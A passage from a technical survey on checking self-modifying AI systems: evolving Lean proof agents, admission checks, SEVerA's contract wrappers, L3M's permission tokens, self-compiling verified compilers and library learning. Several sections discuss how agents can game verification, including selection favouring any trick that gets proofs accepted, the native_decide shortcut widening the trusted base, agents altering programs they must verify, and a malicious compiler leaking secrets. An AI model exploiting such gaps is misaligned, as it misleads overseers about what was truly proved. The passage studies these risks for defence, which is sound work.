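These results are not close to the best on the benchmark. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) reports solving 242 of the 244 problems with a hand-designed workflow and a different model. The evolving run is valuable because it checked every proof the same way as the system changed. The drop at generation 9 made the system less useful, but its verdicts remained as reliable because the 29 proofs from c52 went through the same check as the 110 from c144.

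### What selection kept

Most of the agents that scored well settled on a repair loop. They write a complete proof, run Lean, read the error message and try again. Language models often cite lemmas that don't exist, and many of the agents' new tools deal with this problem. Early agents looked up a name in Lean before using it. Later ones checked names in batches, saved the results and put the exact statements of real lemmas into the next prompt.

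Agents that allowed more repair attempts sometimes solved fewer tasks. An agent that allowed ten attempts per proof solved 36.8% of its active tasks, one that allowed twelve solved 26.3%, and one that allowed 20 to 25 solved 3 of 76 (3.9%). These figures are only roughly comparable because the tasks changed between generations. Long error histories lengthened the prompts, so the model's answers were cut off or hit the 20-minute limit per task.

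Mathematicians usually break a hard theorem into lemmas, and several agents tried to do the same. Agent c22 built a lemma index that needed to start a separate process. The runtime forbids that, and the resulting error crashed the agent on nearly every task. Agent c47 split proofs into self-contained pieces, 173 of which Lean verified, but another 958 were only labels. Agent c141 planned up to five lemmas, proved them one at a time and then tried to assemble the theorem. This often failed because the lemmas didn't fit the context where the theorem needed them.

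A strict output check contributes to the loss of decomposition. The score counted only finished theorems, so a run that proved four lemmas but failed to assemble them scored the same as one that proved nothing. This favored the simpler repair loop. Li and colleagues suggest that rewarding verified lemmas might help preserve decomposition. The runtime could do this without weakening the verification boundary, since it can already verify lemmas separately.

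### The axioms behind "solved"

Agent c52 also began trying native_decide early in its attempts, and later agents kept this shortcut. native_decide suits competition problems that reduce to a finite calculation, such as counting the numbers below 10,000 with some property, but the kernel has to accept the compiled result as an axiom.

Li and colleagues list no rule about which axioms a proof may use. Their ban on top-level commands prevents an agent from openly declaring an axiom or attaching a fast replacement to a library function. But native_decide is a tactic inside a proof, so the ban doesn't cover it. The trusted base for a "solved" theorem can therefore include Lean's compiler and every fast replacement in Lean and Mathlib that a calculation in its proof uses. They don't report how many of the 110 solved problems this affects.

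The agents can't add replacements of their own, so this larger trusted base stays fixed while they evolve. The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation inside well-behaved tactics as generally trustworthy, and a person who uses native_decide to finish an honest proof is unlikely to hit a case where compiled code and the kernel disagree. A population of agents selected for accepted proofs is more likely to hit one, because any trick that gets a proof accepted raises the score. Li and colleagues report no such case, though an axiom check would have settled the matter.

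Such a check takes little effort. The agents ran on Mathlib 4.30.0, so Lean's command for listing axioms would have shown which proofs relied on native_decide. The command also catches gaps that a text search of the proof misses. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) applied it to 44 apparently solved problems whose proofs had passed a scan for "sorry", and only 25 passed.

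*AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter rule to a system that changes even more of itself. The system alternates between retraining a language model and rewriting its harness, the code that manages the model's tools, prompts and control flow, and discards any round that doesn't improve the score on separate tasks. Its check lists the axioms behind every proof and fails any proof that uses native_decide or an axiom the agent introduced. The standard for a complete proof therefore stays the same in every round, even as the model and harness change.

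Large calculations are harder under the stricter rule, but often still possible. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) checks the conjecture that three consecutive whole numbers are never all powerful. A number is powerful if it is divisible by the square of each of its prime factors. The project forbids native_decide and splits the range into 3,204 pieces, and the kernel itself runs the calculation for each piece. An automatic check confirms that no theorem uses axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

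### What an accepted proof leaves open

Agent c144 left 134 of the 244 held-out problems unsolved, and the kernel has nothing to check in those cases. A missing proof doesn't show that a theorem is false, or that the agent would have failed with another hour. The kernel also can't detect a decline in the agents' ability to find proofs, such as the change from c12 to c52, which cut the number of solved problems by more than two thirds. Jana and colleagues guard against such losses with their rule for discarding rounds, which tests performance separately from the proof check.

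The kernel also doesn't check side effects. An agent could delete files or flood a website with requests while it looks for a proof, and the proof would be just as valid. Even checking a proof can be risky, because the fixed runtime has to run the submitted proof script to obtain the proof term, and Lean's tactics can perform arbitrary actions when they run. Li and colleagues isolate the agents' workflow code, but the proof script runs in the trusted side's copy of Lean. The comparator tool in the Lean distribution addresses this risk by building the proof in a sandbox and checking the exported term outside it.

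A proof of correctness also doesn't limit a program's running time unless the specification does. For example, a program can meet the specification of "sort" by going through the rearrangements of a list until it finds an ordered one. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10^18 rearrangements, so this provably correct program is too slow to be useful. The kernel also treats proofs alike regardless of how much they cost to find. Jana and colleagues' system costs $0.32 per attempt on its own and fully solves 36.7% of its test problems within four attempts. Paired with Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, it costs $1.55 per attempt and solves 79.8%.

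Readability is harder to measure than cost. Jana and colleagues use length as a rough proxy, deducting up to a tenth of the reward when a proof is much shorter or longer than a reference proof. They reason that very short proofs tend to rely on heavy automation and long ones meander, which makes both hard for people to follow. Li and colleagues instead require agents to include the proof context but let them choose its format. A root item and one claim are enough to meet the requirement, and the contexts stayed shallow for all 15 generations because their quality didn't affect the score.

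## Checking a learned component before it is used

Lean needs to check a proof only once, but a learned component, such as a library function or a trained model, produces new results each time the system calls it. The system can check each result as it arrives. It can also run an admission check, which examines the component once, before anything calls it, and gives a guarantee about everything the component does afterward.

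### What each kind of check covers

An output check gives a guarantee only about the answers it has examined. An admission check A takes the component g itself, along with some evidence π, and the theorem behind it is

∀g, π. A(g, π) = accept ⇒ (∀x. Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, g(x))).

A single acceptance covers every input x that satisfies the precondition, including untested ones, so callers can use g without checking its answers.

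The kernel's check of "sort" is both an output check on the synthesizer and an admission check on "sort" itself. It is an output check because it covers none of the programs that the synthesizer will produce next.

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, draws the same distinction for compilers. The paper describes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Let S be a source program and T the compiled code, and let S ≈ T mean that T behaves as S prescribes. A verified compiler either reports an error or returns code that satisfies

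∀S, T. Compile(S) = T ⇒ S ≈ T.

A verified validator, which examines compiled code after the fact, satisfies

∀S, T. Validate(S, T) = true ⇒ S ≈ T.

Leroy combines an unverified compiler with a verified validator into a program that compiles a source program, validates the result and reports an error if validation fails. It counts as a verified compiler, even though nobody has proved anything about the compiler inside it. A compiler that reports an error for every program would also count, and Leroy calls it "verified, although useless".

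Rinard (2026), in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean*, describes a compiler that uses both kinds of check. Claude Code wrote all of the compiler's code and proofs in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. The steps that translate a program into an intermediate form and then into assembly code have proofs that cover every program. The optimizations have no such proofs, so each one outputs a certificate with its result, and a verified checker uses the certificate to compare the code before and after. If the checker rejects the certificate, the compiler discards that optimization.

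Rinard chose this split because optimizations change often. The agent wrote and deployed a new rule for assigning values to the processor's registers within several minutes, and no proof had to change. The proved steps were much slower to update, and new features usually preceded their proofs by so long that the project was unverified most of the time. But the proofs of those steps guarantee that compilation of any well-formed program succeeds, which an output check can't do. A system that rewrites its own components faces the same choice, since an admission check covers only the version that passed it.

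### A contract around every model call

Neural networks are hard to admit on these terms because nobody can prove much about what a large model will do on every input, and further training would invalidate the proof. Banerjee and colleagues avoid the problem by placing each model call inside a short piece of ordinary code, here called a wrapper, and proving that the wrapped call meets a contract whatever the model's weights are.

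Suppose the list synthesizer uses a language model for "insert". The wrapper around the model would work like this:

```
guarded_insert x t            requires: t is ordered
  notes = none
  repeat up to 5 times:
      y = model(prompt(x, t, notes))
      if ordered(y) and perm(y, x :: t):  return y
      notes = y, and the conditions that y failed
  return insert x t           (version 1, already proved)
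```

The last step of sorting [3, 1, 3] inserts the first 3 into [1, 3]:

1. The list [1, 3] is ordered, so the precondition holds. The verifier has already established, as part of the proof about "sort", that this is true of every call "sort" makes.
2. The model returns [1, 3]. The list is ordered, but it is not a permutation of [3, 1, 3]. The wrapper rejects it and adds the failed condition to the next prompt.
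3. The model returns [3, 1, 3], which is a permutation but is not ordered. The wrapper rejects this too.
4. The model returns [1, 3, 3]. Both conditions hold, so the wrapper returns this list.

If training on tasks about sets has made the model always drop duplicates, the wrapper rejects all five samples and runs the fallback, version 1 of "insert", which also returns [1, 3, 3]. The proof about "sort" needs no change in either case because it relies only on the contract.

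The method is rejection sampling, in which a program draws candidates from an unreliable source and discards those that fail a test. Feeding the failed conditions back to the model helps it avoid repeating an error. On one benchmark, removing that feedback raised the fallback's share of answers from 5.1% to 9.1% and lowered the success rate from 97.0% to 88.8%.

The proof that a wrapper meets its contract has only two cases. If the answer came from the model, it passed the test, and the test is exact. The contract may combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", but it may not contain "for all" or "there exists", so a program can always evaluate it on actual values. ("Ordered" is allowed because it is a library function that a program can run.) If the answer came from the fallback, the verifier has already proved that the fallback meets the contract. The loop also stops after five attempts,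 so the call always returns. Writing θ for the weights and g_θ for the wrapped call, the result is

∀θ ∀x. Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, g_θ(x)).

Neither case depends on θ, so retraining can't break the contract.

### Verifying first and training afterward

In SEVerA, the system that Banerjee and colleagues built around these wrappers, a language model called the planner proposes wrapped calls for the task, each with its own contract, prompt and fallback. It then writes a Dafny program that uses them. Dafny's verifier checks the fallbacks and the whole program, and returns any failing paths to the planner for another attempt. SEVerA trains the models inside the program only after the program passes.

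One example is a search for a formula that fits noisy data. The true formula is √(1.23x) for x ≥ 0. The specification contains only known lower bounds on the result, x^0.8 for x ≤ 1 and √x for x ≥ 1. The planner first proposes ax + b, where small neural networks choose a and b between 0 and 1. The verifier correctly rejects this, since a = b = 0 gives 0 at x = 1, where the bound is 1.

The next candidate is a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. For x ≤ 1, x^d is at least x^0.8, because lowering the exponent raises the power. For x ≥ 1, x^d is at least √x, because raising the exponent raises the power. Since a is at least 1, multiplying by it keeps the result at or above these bounds. The wrappers keep the networks' values for a and d within their ranges, so the formula always meets the specification. Training then only has to improve the fit, and it settles on a = 1.11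 and d = 0.503, very close to the true formula.

The wrapped program obeys the rules whatever its weights are, so training doesn't have to balance performance against obeying the rules, as it usually does. Training still includes a reward for passing the wrapper's test, to make the program use the fallback less often.

The soundness theorem covers the finished program. If SEVerA returns a program f, then

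φ_A ⇒ ∀x. Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x)),

where φ_A stands for the axioms, a list of assumed facts about the library functions. SEVerA doesn't check these facts, and if one of them is false, the theorem guarantees nothing. One of the published axioms for the formula example is in fact false. It states that x^p ≤ x^q whenever x ≤ 1 and p ≥ q, which for x = −1, p = 2 and q = 1 means 1 ≤ −1. The argument about a·x^d survives because it needs the axiom only for x ≥ 0, but nothing in SEVerA would have caught the mistake. The guarantee also depends on Dafny and its solver, and on Dafny's translation of the verified program into Python, which is the version that runs.

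### Results, and what the guarantee leaves out

Banerjee and colleagues found no violations of the specifications on any benchmark. Performance also improved.

| Benchmark | SEVerA | Best earlier method | Outputs from the fallback | Score of the fallback alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 97.0% | 86.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | 89.1% | 81.6% | 7.9% | 29.3% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 66.0% | 44.7% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
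| τ²-bench, retail | 53.6% | 42.2% | 15.6% | 5.2% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 52.6% | 39.4% | 21.6% | 5.4% |

The theorem doesn't cover the scores, which are measurements. In HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench, the agent adds hints to a Dafny program so that the verifier can prove it correct. The specification requires only that the output is readable Dafny and that the agent has changed nothing except the hints, which prevents it from cheating by altering the program it must verify. The 97.0% is the share of programs that passed verification after the agent added hints.

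GSM-Symbolic consists of school mathematics problems, and the specification requires a grammatically valid expression, not necessarily a correct one. The τ²-bench tasks are customer-service conversations. A checker confirms that each action follows company policy, such as the rules on who can get a refund, before the agent takes it, and the score counts conversations in which the customer's request was resolved.

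Most of these results involved no weight training. The Dafny benchmarks used Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights aren't public, and the τ²-bench conversations were too long to train on at a reasonable cost. Those gains came from search, contracts and repeated attempts. On GSM-Symbolic, where the team trained the model, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 66.0%.

Some of the test sets are small. GSM-Symbolic had 47 test problems, so its result is 31 correct answers against 21. The airline test had 38 conversations, of which SEVerA resolved 20 and the best earlier method with the same small model, Qwen3-8B, resolved 15. The earlier method did better with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 47.3%. SEVerA resolved only about two more conversations than that, too few to show that its small model beats the larger one.

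The theorem holds for every θ, including random weights. A program built around a model with random weights would reject nearly every sample and so almost always return the fallback. It would still have no violations, but it would score close to zero on GSM-Symbolic. Leroy's useless verified compiler has the same problem, but it returns an error, while this program returns what looks like an ordinary answer. Because the problem doesn't show up as violations, anyone running such a system also needs to track how often it uses the fallback. Banerjee and colleagues suggest a variant that raises an error when all the samples fail.

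How much the fallback can do depends on the contract. In the "insert" example, the contract fully determines the answer because a list of numbers has only one ordered permutation. The fallback therefore solves the whole task, and the model adds only overhead. For a task such as arranging book titles so that related books are next to each other, a natural contract requires the output to be a permutation of the input, and a natural fallback returns the list unchanged. This fallback keeps every book but does none of the arranging. Models are most useful for tasks like this, where a contract can exclude bad outcomes but can't define a good one.

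Wrapping a model call doesn't lower the score if the scoring ranks every output that meets the contract above every output that violates it, because the wrapper then only replaces answers with better ones.

### Programs whose types list their permissions

A component can be admitted on the basis of a contract on its outputs, but agents that write their own tools also need limits on what those tools can do to the outside world. Several agent systems admit new tools on the basis of trial runs, which test only the cases they include. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes one framework that checks a new program's syntax, interface and return type and runs it in a mock setting before adding it to the library.

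Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a harness from Amazon that checks the program itself. The harness and the tools that its agents write are both in Lean. A human gives the first agent a grant, which records what the agent may do, such as which directories it may change and which websites it may reach. An agent whose grant lets it create other agents issues their grants, and the harness rejects any that exceed the creating agent's own. At startup the harness turns an agent's grant into tokens, which are values in the program that each stand for one permission. Every function that touches files, the network or other outside systems requires a token as an argument.

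Suppose an agent keeps having to collect the "TODO" notes in a large set of files. Reading each file through the model costs time and money, so the agent writes a short Lean program that does the whole scan. The program declares its footprint, a list of the kinds of operation it uses, which in this case is only reading files. Before offering it to the agent as a tool, the harness makes three checks:

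- **The seal.** The file must contain a single Lean term, with no tactics. The harness checks this before Lean processes the term, because processing Lean code can itself run code. Everything the program refers to must be on the safe side of a list of rules, which exclude natively implemented functions (the fast replacements that can disagree with their definitions), the construction of new tokens, and any axiom beyond Lean's standard three.
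- **The type.** The program must have a type called ToolProgram, which makes available only the operations in the declared footprint. A program that fetches a web page without declaring network access doesn't type-check.
- **The surface.** The footprint may include only the kinds of operation that L3M allows in such programs, and the agent's own tokens must cover them.

The type check makes this an admission check. The program's body cannot name an operation outside its footprint, so the limit applies to every input. The person in charge can also see what a tool can do from its footprint, without studying the code. When the agent runs the program, the program gets only tokens the agent already had.

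The checks don't cover whether the tool is right. A TODO counter that always reports zero would pass all three.

Eisenach and colleagues prove theorems about individual checks, but they describe the overall confinement of a malicious program as "argued by construction and pinned by tests, not proved".

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The accepted file contains none of the forbidden kinds of syntax | Proved |
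| Every definition that the program names directly is one the rules allow | Proved |
| The harness creates a token only for a permission in the grant | Proved |
| No program can forge a token | Enforced when L3M is built, not proved |
| The checks together confine a malicious program, even while Lean loads it | Argued and tested |

The proofs also rely on the part of Lean that turns source text into terms and on the code that carries out the operations. A bug in either could let a program exceed its footprint even though every theorem in the table is true.

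So far the tools have helped only slightly. On 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, agents without a command shell scored 27.0% when they could add their own programs and 24.3% when they couldn't. The gap is about one task, although the team had not tuned its prompts to encourage agents to write programs.

### A compiler that compiles itself

The sorter has a complete specification, but most programs that people want do not. Compilers are an exception, and they can also take part in their own improvement. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (2026), Adam Chlipala proposes compilers as a test case for AI systems that design their own successors. A better compiler for machine-learning code also saves money by reducing the hardware that a data center needs.

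The argument is an induction. Let D be the source code of a compiler, together with a proof that D translates every program correctly. Let c₀ be a correct compiler that is ready to run, and let each new version be the result of compiling D with the previous one:

cₙ₊₁ = cₙ(D).

Suppose cₙ is correct and compiles D to produce cₙ₊₁. Then cₙ₊₁ behaves like D, and since D is a correct compiler, so is cₙ₊₁. The same argument applies in every later round. Each round applies the original theorem to the compiler's own source code, so no new proof is needed.

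The induction alone doesn't produce much improvement. If D is deterministic, every version compiled from it gives identical results, so the versions stop changing after a round or two. Chlipala's challenge therefore requires a compiler that also searches large spaces of alternative programs, using many processors in parallel. If the search has a time limit, a faster version can examine more alternatives and find better code for the next version. Adding an optimization technique would still change D and require a new proof, unless the compiler validates each optimization as Axon does.

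Parts of what the challenge requires already exist. CakeML, a verified compiler for a version of ML, has compiled itself. CompCert can't compile itself, because it compiles C but is written in the language of the Rocq proof assistant. AI agents have also made verified compilers much easier to build. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that ten agents built a small language with five proved optimizations in one weekend, with no human-written code. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes a compiler for Ethereum blockchain programs, with a proof that compiled programs give the same outputs as their sources on all inputs.

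### Why compilers are an easy case

In *Verifying a compiler*, Leroy (2011) calls compilers "complicated programs with a simple specification". The specification is that the compiled code should do what the source program prescribes. Each source program therefore specifies its own translation, and the compiler's designers need to state the general rule only once. They also need an exact mathematical description of the source and target languages, but researchers have already written one for many languages.

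The C language doesn't fix the order in which a program evaluates some expressions, so the source may have several permitted behaviors while the compiled code has only one. A workable specification requires every behavior of the compiled code to be one that the source permits. Optimization depends on the freedom to choose among permitted behaviors, but an untrusted compiler could misuse it.

Chlipala describes a server that compiles confidential programs for many users. When a program has two equally correct translations, a malicious compiler could choose between them based on another user's code, leaking a little of that code each time while still meeting its specification. The time a correct answer takes to arrive can also reveal a secret. Chlipala proposes specifying a set of safe, fixed rules for making such choices and letting the system pick one and keep to it. The compiler could then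 choose any rule that depends only on the program it is compiling.

The formal model for Rinard's compiler had a simpler gap. It described the hardware but contained no rules about the operating system. The compiler had been storing values in x18, a processor register that macOS reserves for its own use, and a correctness proof based on the model could easily have missed the problem. An ordinary test exposed it when a compiled program gave a different result from a reference version.

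Chlipala's next post, *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, describes three kinds of specification for programs in general. Functional correctness defines exactly what a program should compute, and usually takes the most work to prove. Isolation limits what a program can access. Type systems can often check it automatically, so it suits nearly any program, including the tools that L3M's agents write. Side-channel security covers leaks through timing and similar routes.

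The induction over compiler versions needs functional correctness, because an isolated compiler could still produce a faulty successor without touching anything it shouldn't. Sorting programs, parsers and encryption routines also have functional correctness specifications, and the case for admission checks is about as strong for them as for compilers. A customer-service agent has no such specification, because no formula defines a well-handled request. In the airline test, every action SEVerA took complied with the policy, but 18 of the 38 conversations ended without resolving the customer's request.

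## How systems learn new abstractions and what these add to a library

Many of the components that a synthesizer admits come from its own earlier work. In library learning, the system looks for recurring fragments in programs it has already written, names the useful ones and reuses them in later programs. L3M's agents do this informally when they turn a repeated task into a tool. Older systems treat it as a search problem with an exact objective.

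### The objective

The usual measure of a good library is how much it compresses the programs. Let the size of a program be the number of nodes in its syntax tree, roughly one for each function name, variable and constant. Given solved programs ρ₁, …, ρₙ, the learner looks for the library L that minimizes

size(L) + size(ρ₁ rewritten with L) + … + size(ρₙ rewritten with L).

Suppose a fragment of 7 nodes appears in three places, taking up 3 × 7 = 21 nodes. If the library defines it once, the definition takes 7 nodes and each call takes 1, for a total of 10. In general, a fragment of s nodes with k uses takes ks nodes before and s + k afterward, so defining it saves nodes when (k − 1)(s − 1) > 1. A fragment with only one use never meets this condition, which stops the learner from storing every solution whole.

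Real fragments usually differ a little from place to place, so the library function needs arguments, and every call has to supply them. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, use three programs that contain these expressions, with the operator written first:

```
+ 3 (* (+ 2 4) 2)
+ 3 (* 4 (+ 3 x))
+ 3 (* x (+ 2 1))
```

The three expressions have 7 symbols each, so they also total 21. The best abstraction for them is fn0, which takes α and β and returns 3 + α × β. Its body has 5 symbols, and so does each call, such as fn0 (+ 2 4) 2. The new total is 5 + 15 = 20, one fewer than before.

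Short programs matter because they are easier to find. Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of DreamCoder's search as b^d, where b is the number of available building blocks and d is the number a program uses. The base-2 logarithm of this estimate, d × log₂ b, is the program's length in bits when all building blocks are equally likely. A new library entry lowers d for the programs that use it but raises b for every program, so an entry that few programs use can make search slower overall.

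### From DreamCoder to LILO

DreamCoder works in cycles of three phases, one awake and two asleep. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve its training tasks and keeps up to five for each task. In the abstraction phase, it adds the library entries that most reduce the total description length. In the dreaming phase, it trains the neural network that guides its search. Half of the training material is tasks it has solved. For the other half, it draws random programs from the library, runs them to produce new tasks, and solves those.

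The abstraction phase has to find fragments that appear only after programs are rewritten. Two early solutions, one doubling every number in a list and one subtracting 1 from every number, look quite different when their recursion is written out explicitly. After the right rewriting, both contain "map", the function that applies another function to each element of a list. The two programs have about 10^14 possible rewritings, and DreamCoder represents all of them in a structure with a million nodes, which it builds in minutes. On 108 text-editing problems, with ten minutes for each, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterward.

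This rewriting step was still slow and needed a lot of memory. Stitch, a tool by Bowers and colleagues, constructs the abstraction directly, starting from a blank and filling in one piece at a time. The partial abstraction "+ 3 ?", where ? is a blank, matches every expression that adds something to 3. Filling in a blank never adds matches, so the total size of the matching expressions is an upper limit on what any completed version could save. Stitch drops a partial abstraction and all its completions if it has already found an abstraction that saves more than this limit. Compared with DreamCoder's algorithm, Stitch ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and used about a hundredth of the memory, with comparable or better compression.

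Stitch normally compares programs symbol by symbol, so it can miss fragments that mean the same thing but look different. For example, 2 + 1 and 1 + 3 both add 1 to something, but only the first matches the pattern x + 1. *babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022), presented a month after Stitch, also takes a list of equations, such as X + Y = Y + X, and simultaneously searches all the rewritings they allow.

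A set of three drawing programs with 208 nodes in total shows the benefit. Some of the programs scale a hexagon by 1, which has no effect. A learner that compares symbols compresses the set to 72 nodes, counting the library. If this scaling is removed first, the set has only 196 nodes, but the same learner compresses it only to 81, because the hexagons no longer match the pattern for a scaled polygon. Given the equation F = scale(F, 1), babble compresses this smaller set to 72 nodes too. Across DreamCoder's own benchmarks, babble compressed better than DreamCoder and ran 10 to 100 times faster.

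The equations come from the user, and a false one would change what the rewritten programs do. A verified system would need a proof of each equation. Stitch's basic method doesn't have this problem, because expanding the definitions in a rewritten program gives back the original.

Stitch gives its library entries names such as fn_42, which don't help a language model. In *LILO*, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on string-editing tasks. A language model solved 76.1% of the tasks on average with no learned library, but 53.2% when the library included Stitch entries under their original names. LILO has a second model write a name and description for each entry, so that fn_42, a pattern for any vowel, becomes vowel_regex. This raised the rate to 62.9%.

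The full LILO system, which also searches by enumeration, solved 77.1% of these tasks, against 43.9% for DreamCoder. But the language model with enumeration and no learned library solved 76.6%, so most of the gain over DreamCoder came from the model. The library seems to have helped more on drawing tasks (49.0% with it, 37.8% without), although LILO's three runs there had a standard deviation of 22 points.

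### Do language models reuse what they store?

Later work on theorem proving looked at reuse directly. LEGO-Prover, a language-model agent for the proof assistant Isabelle, runs some processes that write lemmas to a shared store while others prove theorems. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) reports that LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas, but that a version that could not share lemmas between problems performed similarly on a sample of problems.

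Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, then ran LEGO-Prover with newer models. In their largest experiment, the prompts contained 583 different stored lemmas and the system produced 189 successful proofs. No stored lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof. Each attempt cost about six times as much as one with a simpler method that keeps no library. With equal budgets, the simpler method solved 35.9% of the problems and LEGO-Prover solved 17.5%.

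A year later, Si and other researchers built a more successful system, *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which applies DreamCoder's cycle to lemmas in Lean. In the wake phase, the system tries to prove a training set of theorems and breaks the difficult ones into smaller theorems. In the sleep phase, it groups the smaller theorems by meaning and asks a language model for general lemmas that would help prove each group. Each new lemma must have a proof that Lean accepts. The system removes near-duplicates and, when the library is full, the lemmas it has used least. After five cycles, the library for each area of mathematics has fewer than 100 lemmas.

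| Version of DreamProver | Inequality problems solved (of 154) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| One pass instead of repeated cycles | 76 |
| One pass, without grouping | 53 |
| No library | 55 |

Without grouping, the library became too large for the system to find the useful lemmas, and it performed slightly worse than with no library.

The evidence of reuse is much better than LEGO-Prover's, but uneven. Proofs of unseen problems used 58% of the learned lemmas, averaged across three areas. In inequalities, 35 lemmas account for 93 uses, while in number theory 29 lemmas account for only 37, so most of those were used once. Zhang and colleagues also report 48% fewer output tokens than an earlier agent, but that figure covers only proving the test problems and excludes the tokens used to learn the library.

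A system can also learn new tactics, the instructions that make up proof scripts. *Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (Xin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents TacMiner, a tool that extracts tactics from existing Rocq proofs. TacMiner compares which steps depend on which, not the order in which they are written, so it can recognize a recurring pair of steps even when unrelated steps separate them. The learned tactics made the proofs 26% shorter, compared with 9% for an earlier method. In a test on 50 theorems, an automated prover proved 172% more with the learned tactics than without them.

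Agents outside mathematics store "skills". *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of 124 papers, uses the word for code functions, written instructions, workflow graphs and small add-ons to a model's weights. It found that checking new skills and repairing old ones repeatedly mattered, and that simple retrieval can get worse as a library grows. *SkillOps* (2026) calls the accumulated defects "skill technical debt" and repairs them using fixed rules, with almost no model calls. *SELM* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) records how useful each skill has been and removes those that don't help.

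*Skill-V* (2026) comes closest to an admission check. Its executable skills have contracts, and when a contract's verdict differs from the outcome, the system uses the case as a counterexample. It commits a revised contract only after deterministic validation. This is stricter than asking a model whether the revision looks right, but it is not necessarily a proof.

None of these agents optimizes compression as directly as Stitch does, but compression may be the wrong target. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025), which uses language models to move shared code into libraries, lists as a limitation that compression may not correlate with reuse.

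### Five kinds of library entry

How the kernel handles a library entry depends on the entry's kind, regardless of its origin. DreamCoder, Stitch, babble and LILO add only definitions, DreamProver adds lemmas, and TacMiner adds proof-search procedures. The list synthesizer's helper "insert" could give rise to an entry of any of five kinds.

| Kind of entry | Example for "insert" | What the kernel checks | What can go wrong |
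|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The code of version 1 | It has a valid type and a new name, and any recursion ends | It defines the wrong function |
| Proved lemma | Inserting x into l gives a permutation of x :: l, with a proof | The proof, once | Nobody needs it |
| Axiom | The same claim without a proof | The claim is a well-formed statement | It is false, and then everything is provable |
| Proof-search procedure | A tactic that does induction on the list and splits on x ≤ h | Nothing in the procedure, but every proof it produces | It fails, or wastes time |
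| Natively compiled implementation | Fast machine code that runs in place of the definition | Nothing | It computes something else |

A skill that consists of written instructions fits none of these. It has no formal content for a kernel to check, and it affects only what the system tries next.

### Why a definition is safe and an axiom may not be

Suppose T is everything in the library before "insert" arrives, and T′ is T with the new entry. T′ is a conservative extension of T if, for every statement φ that uses only the old vocabulary,

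T′ proves φ ⇒ T proves φ.

A definition passes this test because it is only an abbreviation. In any proof in T′ of a statement that doesn't mention "insert", we can replace the name with its definition wherever it occurs. The result is a proof of the same statement that uses only the old vocabulary. This works even though "insert" is recursive, because Lean expresses the recursion through the general rule for lists, which T already contains.

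*Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (Gengelbach, Åman Pohjola and Weber, 2021) proves a related property for Isabelle's logic using models. A model assigns a meaning to each symbol so that all the axioms are true. The paper shows that any model of the old theory T extends to a model of the new theory T′ in which every symbol that doesn't depend on the new definition can keep its meaning. If φ is false in some model of T, it stays false in the extended model, so T′ can't prove it.

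Definitions are safe only under conditions that the kernel has to enforce. One is that the recursion ends. If a system could define

insert x l = x :: insert x l,

then the length of the result would be one more than itself, and 0 = 1 would follow. Another is that the name is new. If the equations for both versions of "insert" held under one name, insert 3 [1, 3] would equal both [1, 3, 3] and [1, 3], and 3 would equal 2.

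Isabelle complicates both conditions by allowing one name to have several definitions for types that don't overlap, such as + for natural numbers and for integers. An earlier proof that such definitions are conservative relied on wrong assumptions inherited from previous work. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach found and corrected these when they formalized the underlying construction in a proof assistant. The code that admits definitions is therefore as critical as the code that checks proofs. In Lean4Lean, the step that adds entries to the environment is still unverified.

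A conservative definition can still be the wrong one. Version 2 of "insert", which drops duplicates, is as conservative as version 1. It doesn't make any false statement provable, but it is the wrong helper for "sort". Changing a learned function's definition also changes the meaning of any specification that mentions the function.

An axiom can break conservativity because a system can assert nearly anything as one. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, Lean requires only that the statement be a valid type. Suppose the synthesizer adds the axiom that insert x t is ordered for every x and t, omitting the precondition that t is ordered. The axiom holds in every test on an ordered list. But by definition, insert 2 [3, 1] is [2, 3, 1], which isn't ordered. The axiom and the definition together prove "False", from which every statement in the old vocabulary follows, including 0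 = 1.

A true axiom can still be non-conservative. An axiom that uses only the old vocabulary is conservative exactly when T could already prove it, in which case the system could have added it as a lemma instead. A true statement that T can't prove adds a new fact, and the kernel has no check that distinguishes it from a false one. Banerjee and colleagues published an exponent rule for SEVerA that is false for negative numbers, and it entered their library this way.

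In Lean, an unfinished lemma also acts as an axiom. Its placeholder, `sorry`, uses the axiom `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, according to Lean's documentation.

Some proof assistants, including HOL4, offer a safer way to state a contract without revealing the code, called constant specification. To introduce "insert" this way, the system supplies a term that meets the contract, such as version 1, and a proof that it does. The proof assistant then adds a constant whose only stated property is the contract. The library gets the same short statement as it would from an axiom, and the extension remains conservative.

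### Lemmas, procedures and compiled code

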